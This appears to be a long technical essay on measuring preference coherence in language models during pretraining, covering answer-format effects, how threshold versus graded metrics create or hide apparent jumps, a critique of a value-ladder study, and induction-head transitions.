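The simplest control is to put factual questions into the preference prompt at every checkpoint. Asking "Which option mentions a kayak?" tests symbol binding on the same sentences as the preference questions. Asking which of two cities has more people also tests whether the model can compare two options and report the result.

If coherence and factual accuracy rise together, an improved ability to answer questions may explain both. If coherence rises only after factual accuracy has levelled off near 100%, a sudden gain in symbol binding is unlikely to have caused the rise. The extra questions take some compute, and a wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know the fact. Answering the kayak question correctly also doesn't show that the model can weigh one outcome against another.

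Yes/no questions don't require the model to choose a letter, but they can be just as unreliable. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* also leaves out BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions. Several models scored below the 62% they would have got by always giving the more common answer, and scores moved by ten points between training runs with different seeds.

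### Scoring the full text of each option

In the cloze format, the researcher gives the model the question without the options and compares how probable each option's text is as a continuation. This avoids symbol binding and works much earlier in training. OLMo-1B's final checkpoint scored 97% this way on the two-option colour test, compared with 48% by letter. For OLMo-7B-0424, Gu and colleagues found that cloze scores on MMLU gave a useful signal while letter scores were still at chance, although letter scores became the better measure later.

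Developers have adopted the cloze format for this reason. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) describes a contest to design better tests for early training, with a cloze version of MMLU as the baseline. The organisers' retrospective, TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, reports that this version produces informative learning curves where the standard format does not. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* recommends cloze scoring for small experiments and adds scoring by answer letter in the main run. *Olmo 3* also scores the correct answer's text when comparing small models.

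These methods don't carry over easily to preferences. In the cloze format, the model never sees the two outcomes together, so each outcome gets the same score whatever the alternative is. Choosing the higher score in every pair always produces a transitive ordering, so even an untrained network would pass a transitivity test. Cloze scoring may show which outcomes a model favours, but it can't test whether the model's choices are transitive.

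A possible solution is to list both outcomes in the prompt and then score their full texts instead of the letters. In *MMLU evaluation setting*, the Hugging Face user jordane95 asked a dataset's maintainers whether they had tried this on MMLU. One replied that it generally did worse than either letters or cloze, but gave no numbers.

Full-text scores also depend on length and wording. Suppose one outcome has 5 tokens with a probability of 10% each, and another has 12 tokens with a probability of 20% each. The first is over 2,000 times as probable as a whole, but the second has the higher probability per token, so the model's apparent preference depends on the scoring rule. Gu and colleagues compare four rules: no adjustment, dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, dividing it by the number of characters, and comparing the text's probability with and without the question. The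 last seems the most suitable for outcomes because it keeps common phrases from scoring higher just for being common, but it requires extra computation.

The better format also varies by task. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared letters and cloze on 22 models. Letters gave higher scores on MMLU (63.6% vs. 40.1%), while cloze gave higher scores on HellaSwag (70.8% vs. 34.4%), where the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. They conclude that letters suit explicit comparisons and cloze suits natural continuations. A preference question is an explicit comparison, so letters are probably the better choice once a model can use them.

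Gu and colleagues recommend scoring each model in both formats and keeping the better result. That makes sense for questions with correct answers. In a study of preferences across a training run, it would mean switching measures partway through, and the switch could itself produce a jump. It would be safer to use both formats at every checkpoint and plot the results separately.

### Worked examples and fine-tuning

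Worked examples in the prompt can show a model what kind of answer to give. They should be factual, since an example that chose the kayak over the parrot would also show the model what to prefer, and the correct answer should be "A" as often as "B". But they don't always work. With three examples, OLMo-1B still scored only 52% on the two-option colour test, and Lee and colleagues found that even ten examples often failed to make up for an unsuitable format. Models also learn how to use examples in the prompt during pretraining, so a jump in coherence might reflect that skill instead.

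Bunn and colleagues propose briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint on other multiple-choice questions before testing it. After 32,000 training examples from a science test and a commonsense test, OLMo-1B scored 100% on the two-option colour test. Training on the commonsense questions alone raised its score only to 60%. With both sets of questions, the model reached 57.9% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 24.7% when scored by answer letter before fine-tuning and 46.1% with full-text scoring. But on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the fine-tuned model scored 62.4%, below the 73.4% reached with full-text scoring.

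The main drawback of fine-tuning for studying preferences is that it changes the weights the researcher wants to study. Buchanan and Foster gave Llama 3.1 8B a chosen attitude to risk with less than an hour of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on science questions might have much less effect, because they were training preferences directly, but a researcher would need to check, for example by fine-tuning the final checkpoint on the same science questions and seeing whether its preferences change.

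### Reading the hidden states

A probe of the hidden states doesn't require the model to answer with a letter, so researchers can use probes from the first checkpoint onward. As with finished models, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. A related method converts a hidden state directly into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, to see which answer scores highest. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that this can miss information the network stores in another form, so finding nothing in the earlier layers is weak evidence that the information is absent there.

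They also use activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one prompt into the processing of another and checks whether the answer changes. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, they traced the choice of letter mainly to layer 24 of 32. But their procedure requires the model to answer both prompts correctly, so it can't be used on checkpoints that haven't yet learned to bind letters to answers.

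## How the score can create or hide a jump

Even if a checkpoint answers every question based on its content, the scoring method can make coherence appear to jump. A graded score changes continuously with the model's probabilities. A threshold score counts an answer, or a pattern of answers, as wholly right or wholly wrong, so it can stay flat for a long time while the probabilities improve, then change suddenly.

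### The metric argument

Schaeffer and colleagues used this difference to explain jumps between small and large models. As language models grow, their loss per token tends to fall smoothly, but many tests give credit only when the whole answer is correct. If each token is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is entirely correct with probability p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors aren't independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

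The table below shows an invented family of models whose loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), and each answer has five tokens.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Each token right | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
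| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

Each model gets clearly fewer tokens wrong than the one before, but when only fully correct answers count, the two smallest models both look incapable and the ability seems to appear with the third. A short test exaggerates the apparent jump, because the smallest model would probably get none of 100 questions right. Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute apparent jumps to small test sets and to a shortage of large models to test.

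In a multiple-choice test, the jump comes from giving no credit until the right option becomes the most likely one, then giving full credit. A preference question works the same way if the researcher records only which letter is more likely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument in three ways. They first gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy jumped with size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. Still, four models can't show much about smoothness, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

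The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In a hand-labelled list of jumps, over 92% occurred under two metrics, both threshold metrics. That figure would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since more jumps will appear under widely used metrics anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped, using the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), and the jumps disappeared.

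For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, they got a sharp jump. They got another by giving an image classifier credit only if it labelled several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced the jumps seen in language models.

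"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some will jump by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, although its own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. It states that nothing in the paper rules out real emergent abilities.

### Replies

Wei replies that people often care about whether the whole answer is right. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. How far this applies to preferences depends on the purpose. Complete loops matter to someone worried that an agent could lose money by trading in circles. A graded score is better for someone who wants to know how training builds an ordering, because it shows progress before the loops disappear.

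Wei also argues that a smooth score makes a jump unsurprising only if researchers can use the score to predict it, and he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. In his own work, loss improved in models whose accuracy was still random, but he could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise sharply. He adds that some jumps remain when the score is changed. On a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss had a large kink, and on some BIG-Bench tasks, partial-credit scores rose sharply at the same model size as strict ones.

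One objection is that testing more model sizes in between would fill in the gaps. Wei replies that a curve that is flat and then rises is still hard to extrapolate, even if it looks smooth close up. This part of the dispute is easier to settle within a training run, because saving more checkpoints takes far fewer resources than training more models.

In line with Wei's point that some jumps survive, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a bend that graded scores did not remove. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that both sides of the debate rely too much on curves. They hold that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that the most convincing evidence is a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability and that researchers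 can alter to change the behaviour. For preferences, that might be a shared scale of outcomes inside the network. Their standard is demanding, and by their account most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have not been tested against it.

### When a graded score misleads

A graded score can improve while the model learns nothing about the task. On a question with four options, a model that gives 25% to each has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that gives 70% to an option picked at random and 10% to each of the others averages 1.02. If training turns the second model into the first, the score improves by 0.27 with no gain in knowledge. On MMLU, Du and colleagues found that the Brier score was already falling while accuracy was at chance. This weakens the LaMDA result, since part of a smooth improvement in Brier score may only reflect the model becoming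 less overconfident.

Graded scores can also hide real jumps, usually through averaging. Suppose a researcher follows 1,000 triples of outcomes through 100 checkpoints, and each triple's cycle probability drops once, from 25% to 5%, between two consecutive checkpoints. If ten triples drop at each checkpoint, the average falls by 0.2 percentage points every time. The plot of the average is then a straight line, even though every triple changed abruptly.

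Averages have hidden such changes in real training runs. When Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention, the model made a series of breakthroughs in using the preceding words, starting with the longest stretches of text, while the validation loss looked smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* gives an example from a small model trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the training examples by their loss curves separated the digit positions but missed the skill of carrying a digit. That skill showed up only when the paper also split the changes in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved.

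Averaging over training runs can also hide a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models of many sizes on addition, with hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, so average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, while the most common accuracy jumped. Likewise, average coherence over ten pretraining runs could rise gradually even if it jumped in every run, at a different step each time.

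Plotting each run and each group of questions separately therefore helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends splitting results by difficulty, because mixing easy and hard items can hide smooth progress within each group and create an apparent threshold. In a preference study, a researcher could separate the triples that are easy for the final checkpoint to rank from those that are hard.

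### One smooth process, several curves

Suppose a language model ranks a parrot above a bicycle and the bicycle above a train ticket, with equal gaps in average utility. Let d be the gap between neighbouring items divided by the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities. Under the Thurstonian model, the language model chooses the higher-ranked of two neighbours with probability p = Φ(d) and the parrot over the ticket with probability q = Φ(2d).

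With these values, the formula for cycle probability becomes

p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)²q

The table shows the cycle probability as d grows steadily from 0 to 2 and the order of the outcomes stays the same. It covers single answers, majority votes over 21 answers per pair (an odd number, to avoid ties), and majority votes over unlimited answers.

| d | Cycles, single answers | Cycles, majority of 21 | Cycles, unlimited answers | Decisiveness |
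|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 5% | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4% | almost 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | almost 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.05% | almost 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

The majority vote causes the sudden drop in loops. With unlimited answers, loops vanish as soon as d exceeds zero, because even a 50.1% preference wins the vote. (At exactly zero, every vote is a tie, and the 25% figure comes from breaking ties with a coin flip.) With 21 answers, nearly all the loops are gone by d = 0.5, a quarter of the way through. A researcher with access to the weights can read the probabilities directly and record the likelier letter. This is equivalent to taking unlimited answers, so it can produce a sharper jump than sampling does.

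The curve for single answers is gentler but still S-shaped. Let x be p − ½ and y be q − ½. The cycle probability is then ¼ + x² − 2xy. While d is small, y is about twice x, so the cycle probability is about ¼ − 3x². The curve starts flat because x² is very small when x is small. At d = 0.1, the model already chooses the better neighbour 54% of the time and decisiveness has reached 0.11, but the cycle probability has fallen only from 25% to 24.5%. Decisiveness grows in proportion to x, so it has no flat start. It rises fastest at the beginning and then levels off.

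A logarithmic vertical axis makes the change appear to happen at the end. Mazeika and colleagues report the logarithm of the cycle probability, on which the fall from 0.6% to 0.05% takes up more height than the fall from 25% to 4%. The curve would get steadily steeper just as the last few cycles disappeared.

On a logarithmic horizontal axis, even decisiveness can appear to take off late. Suppose d grows in proportion to the number of tokens and reaches 2 at 1,000 billion. Decisiveness is then 0.00 at 1 billion tokens, 0.02 at 10 billion, 0.21 at 100 billion and 0.97 at 1,000 billion.

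We can separate the process from the score by converting each probability back into a gap, d, and plotting d over training. A model that chooses the better neighbour 84% of the time has a d of 1. If the estimated d grows steadily while the cycle rate drops abruptly, the abruptness comes from the score. The conversion fails for extreme preferences, because 20 identical answers out of 20 correspond to an infinite gap.

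In a real set of outcomes, the gaps vary widely. Majority votes would become consistent early for the kayak and the asteroid, and much later for two similar policies. An average over 500 outcomes should therefore show a less abrupt jump than the table does.

### Value ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) report a case where the choice of score reverses the result. They reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into seven-step ladders, with the original outcome in the middle. One ladder goes from a faint flicker of contentment, through "A human is happy for ten minutes", to happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

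They started from 510 outcomes and kept those with a quality that could be made better or worse, leaving out sums of money and yes-or-no policies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and GPT-5.5 audited 146 of them. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 picked the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the intended order. They also checked for steps that changed something besides the intended quality. Nine ladders passed this check, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The inconclusive ones remained eligible, so some of the 100 ladders in the final set may contain flawed steps.

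Each model compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, such as "1 alligator is saved from death". It answered each question 20 times, 10 times in each order. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, where a win rate is the share of answers that chose the ladder's step. Each model has 3,000 such curves, and Ajayi and colleagues scored them in several ways:

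- **Strict monotonicity** is the share of curves in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Equal win rates pass.
- **Isotonic R²** measures how closely each curve matches the best curve that only rises or only falls. A perfect match scores 1.
- **Rising curves** are those with a statistically significant upward trend, according to the Jonckheere–Terpstra test.
- **AUC** measures how well the step and the comparison statement predict held-out choices. Random predictions score 0.5.

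They also checked how often each model picked the better of two steps from the same ladder. The table shows all 16 configurations.

| Model | Reasoning | Direct accuracy | Strict monotonicity | Isotonic R² | Rising curves | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2% | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% | 0.961 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | off | 98.6% | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% | 0.942 |
| Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 0.930 | 63.5% | 0.942 |
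| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2% | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% | 0.954 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | on | 94.2% | 74.0% | 0.958 | 74.3% | 0.953 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | off | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.965 | 89.6% | 0.891 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | on | 97.5% | 70.7% | 0.955 | 75.8% | 0.952 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | off | 95.9% | 60.0% | 0.893 | 81.5% | 0.857 |
| Mistral Small | on | 98.9% | 59.8% | 0.949 | 84.0% | 0.935 |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4% | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% | 0.939 |
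| Ministral 3B | off | 90.8% | 58.2% | 0.916 | 83.6% | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5% | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% | 0.854 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | off | not measured | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% | 0.794 |

On average, the models chose the better step 97.3% of the time in direct comparisons, but only 59.5% of their curves passed the strict test. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to the ladders but lack the ordered preferences that coherence requires, and that coherence does not emerge with capability.

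A strict score of 59.5% is possible even when most individual steps pass, because a curve has to pass at six consecutive steps. The score therefore behaves like p^L with L = 6. If the steps were independent, a 92% chance of passing each one would give about 60%. The majority choices form a loop only if the win rate falls from above 50% to below it. If one step beats the alligator 95% of the time and the next beats it 90% of the time, the win rate has fallen, but both steps still beat the alligator. The website for *Incoherent Values?* nevertheless describes a fall in the win rate as a loop. Ajayi and colleagues define a measure based on crossings of the 50% line, but they leave it out of their results tables.

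Whether coherence rises with size depends on the measure. Without reasoning, direct accuracy rises from GPT-5.4 Nano to Mini to the full model, but Mini scores highest on strict monotonicity, and Nano has the most rising curves. Direct accuracy is weak evidence here because all the scores are close to 100% and another OpenAI model selected the ladders.

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 points in the GPT-5.4 models, by about 4 in Opus and by 2 in Nemotron, but lowered it by 9 in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. It reduced the share of rising curves in all six models tested with and without reasoning. A likely reason is that decisive models produce flat curves. If a model always saves the alligator whatever the ladder offers, its win rate is 0 at every step, which passes the strict test but shows no upward trend. For Opus with reasoning, 42% of curves don't rise significantly and only 20% fail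 the strict test, so at least 22% pass without a significant rise.

Strict monotonicity also varied by topic, from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species without reasoning, and from 39% to 89% with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this variation as evidence that the results are not just noise, and suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. But the set has only three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species and one on religion, so a few unusual ladders could account for much of the difference.

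### GLM-4.5 before and after post-training

GLM-4.5 is the only model in the study with results from both before and after post-training. GLM-4.5 Base passes the strict test on 10.1% of curves, and the post-trained hybrid without reasoning passes on 79.5%. But the base model has a slightly higher isotonic R² (0.964 against 0.957), and more of its curves rise significantly. The website presents the strict result as "strong support" for the view that a base model is a superposition of many personas and that post-training selects from them.

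The two versions' preferences were measured differently. The hybrid generated letters at a temperature of 0, so it always gave its most likely answer. If nothing else varies, the ten repeats in each order are identical, and a win rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Seven steps then share three possible values, so ties are unavoidable, and ties pass the strict test. For the base model, Ajayi and colleagues read the log-probabilities, which are rarely exactly equal.

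Suppose a model's probabilities of choosing the seven steps over the alligator are 52, 55, 54, 58, 61, 60 and 64%. The curve fails the strict test because it twice dips by one point, though its isotonic R² is 0.99. If the researcher instead records only the most likely answer, and it is the same in both orders, the same preferences give seven win rates of 100%, and the curve passes.

The study doesn't explain how it turned log-probabilities into win rates, but its results imply that the win rates took more than three values. At least 77% of the base model's curves rise significantly but fail the strict test. If win rates could only be 0, 50 or 100%, no such curve could have an isotonic R² above 0.92, and the average over all curves could not exceed 0.94. The actual average is 0.964, so most of the dips must be small.

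Ties therefore probably explain part of the gap between 10.1% and 79.5%. Ajayi and colleagues did not test for this, so nobody has measured how large that part is. They could test it by rounding the base model's probabilities to the most likely letter in each order and scoring the curves again, or by reading the hybrid's log-probabilities. Their own explanation, that the base model has a strong trend in the wrong direction, conflicts with their finding that 87.4% of its curves rise.

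Some of the gap may be real, because the base model's choices are harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.794 compared with 0.942 for the hybrid. But an AUC for single choices also depends on decisiveness, since answers close to coin flips are hard to predict reliably. Using the true order of the steps instead of a shuffled one raises the AUC by 0.20 for the base model and 0.24 for the hybrid, a far smaller difference between the models than on the strict test. The format could also have held the base model back. Comparing steps within ladders might have helped to show this, but the team lacked the GPUs to run that comparison on the base model.

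*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used a different measure of consistency and found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned models, and more uniform across topics. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things, but together they make it hard to say that post-training increases coherence in general.

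The strict test could make learning look like a loss of coherence if it were applied to a training run. An early checkpoint that always answers "A" has a win rate of 50% at every step, so every curve is flat and the checkpoint scores 100%. Once the model starts to respond to the content, small dips appear in the curves and the score falls sharply. It might recover later as the preferences become decisive. Sampling at a temperature above 0 would add false dips. If two neighbouring steps both have a true win rate of 70% and each is sampled 20 times, the higher step will have the lower measured win rate about 43% of the time.

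### Preference measures and their distortions

Researchers can use at least one graded measure and one threshold measure to check whether a jump appears in both. The table lists the main measures and how each can mislead.

| Measure | Type | Distortion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each choice | Graded | Position bias can make a real preference look like indifference |
| Likelier answer for each pair | Threshold | Flips when a probability crosses 50%, however small the change |
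| Cycle probability, single answers | Graded | Hardly moves at first, then falls in an S-shape |
| Cycles among majority choices | Threshold | Falls off a cliff as soon as preferences are detectable, and more answers sharpen the cliff |
| Logarithm of cycle probability | Graded | Exaggerates late changes, when few loops remain |
| Decisiveness | Graded | Rises with confidence alone, and fitted values can hide loops |
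| Utility-model accuracy on held-out pairs | Threshold | Counts a near-tie as heavily as a strong preference |
| Squared error on held-out pairs | Graded | Can improve just because the predictions move towards 50% |
| Direct accuracy within ladders | Threshold | Is so close to 100% in finished models that it barely separates them |
| Strict monotonicity | Threshold | Passes flat curves and fails tiny dips |
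| Isotonic R² | Graded | Ignores the size and direction of the trend |
| Share of significantly rising curves | Threshold | Fails flat curves, and identical repeated answers inflate significance |
| AUC for held-out choices | Graded | Rises with decisiveness even if the ordering stays the same |

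## Transitions that do not depend on the score

Some changes in pretraining are abrupt even under graded scores. The clearest case comes early, when a model suddenly learns to continue patterns in its input and, at the same time, forms mechanisms called induction heads. Induction heads have no direct connection with preferences, but they show that ordinary pretraining can produce a real jump.

### How an induction head works

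An attention head is a component that, at each token, takes in information from earlier tokens. Its attention pattern is a set of weights, adding up to 1, that determine how much it takes from each. An induction head, with the help of another head in an earlier layer, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it.

Suppose the text so far is "Dr Quill waved. Then Dr", with each word and the full stop counting as one token.

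1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Quill" now holds two facts: the token here is "Quill", and the token before it was "Dr".
2. At the second "Dr", the induction head looks for an earlier position whose preceding token was "Dr". It finds "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" forward, which makes "Quill" more probable as the next token.

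The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so the name Dr Quill doesn't need to have appeared in the training data. It does require two layers, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, and heads in the same layer run in parallel.

### The original finding

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks 34 models through training, from one-layer networks to a model with 13 billion parameters. It measures in-context learning as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th, because a model that uses context well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th.

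This score was below 0.15 nats at first (a nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms). It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there for the rest of the run. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with 1.16 times at a score of 0.15.

Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues detected them by showing the models random token sequences repeated twice and checking whether any head attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. The loss curve also had a bump, the only period in training when the fall in loss sped up rather than slowed down. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

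In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. We would expect both changes from a mechanism that copies earlier text.

The evidence that the transition is sudden is better for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models about every 50 million tokens, so dozens of snapshots fall inside the transition. They saved the large models only each time the number of training steps doubled, so most of them have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. These are too few to show much about the shape of the curve.

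Changes in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) do not by themselves explain the transition, because the one-layer models had the same learning rate schedule and no transition. The two did overlap in the small models, where the learning rate increased until 1.5 billion tokens and the transition came at about 1 to 3 billion.

None of this is visible in the finished models. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both score about 0.4 at the end of training.

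### Cause or coincidence

Olsson and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time. In the first, they changed the architecture so that each token's key (the information that later tokens match against) was a blend of its own key and the previous token's. This lets a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier than usual.

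In the second experiment, the researchers removed attention heads one at a time from the trained networks. Some of the small models had only attention layers, without the MLP layers that usually sit between them and process each token separately. In these models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. The researchers did not run this experiment on the large models because of the cost. The table gives their own rating of the evidence.

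| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the main rival explanation is that other mechanisms built from several attention heads form at the same time and cause much of the jump. The jump would still be real if so, but its explanation would change.

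An all-or-nothing metric can't explain this jump, because the jump appears in the loss and the attention weights, which are both continuous.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* used both a threshold score and a finer one to test how well models complete a repeated pair of tokens. Accuracy, which counts only the model's top choice, rose slightly later than the other measures. But the average rank of the correct token also changed abruptly, even though it improves when the token moves from last place to second.

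### What sets the timing

The same study found that the timing depends on how the developer feeds text to the model. If B is the number of text sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads begin to form after about

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. Doubling the batch size therefore increases the number of tokens needed by about 55%, but reduces the number of steps by about 23%. The correlation between predicted and observed timing was 0.986 across 35 models. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Nor did the random seed matter much: with three seeds for each of six set-ups, the timing typically varied by no more than about 16%.

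Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints, uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The formula gives about 820 million tokens, or step 390 of 143,000, 0.3% of the way through the run. OLMo's first checkpoint is at 4 billion tokens, probably after the transition is over.

The formula fits the original finding less well. It predicts a change at about 370 million tokens for the batches that Olsson and colleagues used, but their small models changed at 1 to 3 billion. Their sequences were longer than any used to fit the formula, and their slow increase in learning rate may have caused some of the delay. The formula seems safer for comparing similar set-ups than for predicting when the change will occur in a new one.

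When more of the training passages contained repeated pairs of tokens, induction heads grew stronger and formed more steeply, but they started forming at about the same time. They didn't form at all with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. So even a real transition can look more or less sudden depending on how often the new skill helps predict the training data.

### Jumps that hide behind smooth curves

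*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) trained a small two-layer network on a task that can't be solved by copying. Each prompt contains four labelled items and a fifth that the network has to label. The network must work out from the examples which of three labelling schemes applies. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, and a different circuit (a set of network parts that work together) was responsible for each.

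The first circuit doesn't use the examples. It limits the answer to labels the item can have but can't determine which of the three schemes applies, so accuracy stays between 30% and 40%. The second circuit uses the labels in the examples, but not the items they belong to, to eliminate possible answers. Suppose there are only two schemes, an item is red in one and blue in the other, and no two items share a label within a scheme. If another item in the examples is red, this one must be blue. With eight labels, elimination should give an accuracy of 79%, and a network restricted to this circuit came very close. In the main experiment, the second circuit reached about 75%. The third circuit matches each label to its item and gets every answer right.

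When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads instead of one, the jumps in accuracy became much less distinct, because one head settled into the first circuit while the other developed the third. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth rise in preference coherence would not rule out sudden changes inside the network.

The Shakespeare model of Hong and Hong shows the opposite combination, in which the loss stayed smooth while other measures jumped. In results averaged over five seeds, the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in an S-shaped jump, and other statistics changed around epochs 230 to 250 of 600. Hong and Hong say that the metric argument does not apply because their measures are continuous, but computing them starts with sorting each generated word into correct or incorrect. A model that writes "yo" for "you" gets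 no credit for two correct letters, so a steady improvement in predicting letters could produce the same jump. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the bump in the loss that accompanies induction heads.

### Two groups of outcomes

If performance can jump during training, it may jump in some runs and not in others. Zhao and colleagues found that their addition models fell into two groups. To check whether the all-or-nothing score had created the groups, they replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained.

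They found something similar in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times with different seeds. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of runs scored close to 0% on MMLU because the models failed to answer in the right format, and another scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The loss on the questions also split into groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss formed one smooth group, so it did not show the split. With the same data, every run of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached at least about guessing level.

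In a third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct one and a simpler one based on word order. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, a model that always follows the correct rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the simpler rule scores 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

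The models that scored 0% on correct English were as coherent as those that scored 100%, since they too followed one rule every time. Two pretraining runs could likewise both end up with coherent preferences but rank the outcomes differently. Averaging their choices before computing a coherence score would make both look undecided.

These experiments show that whether a model acquires a skill can depend on chance. Because they compare models at the end of training, they don't show how quickly a model acquires the skill in a successful run.

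### Sudden gains at unpredictable steps

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies abrupt transitions in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one simple task, the model sees a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and has to supply that number. Other simple tasks include completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

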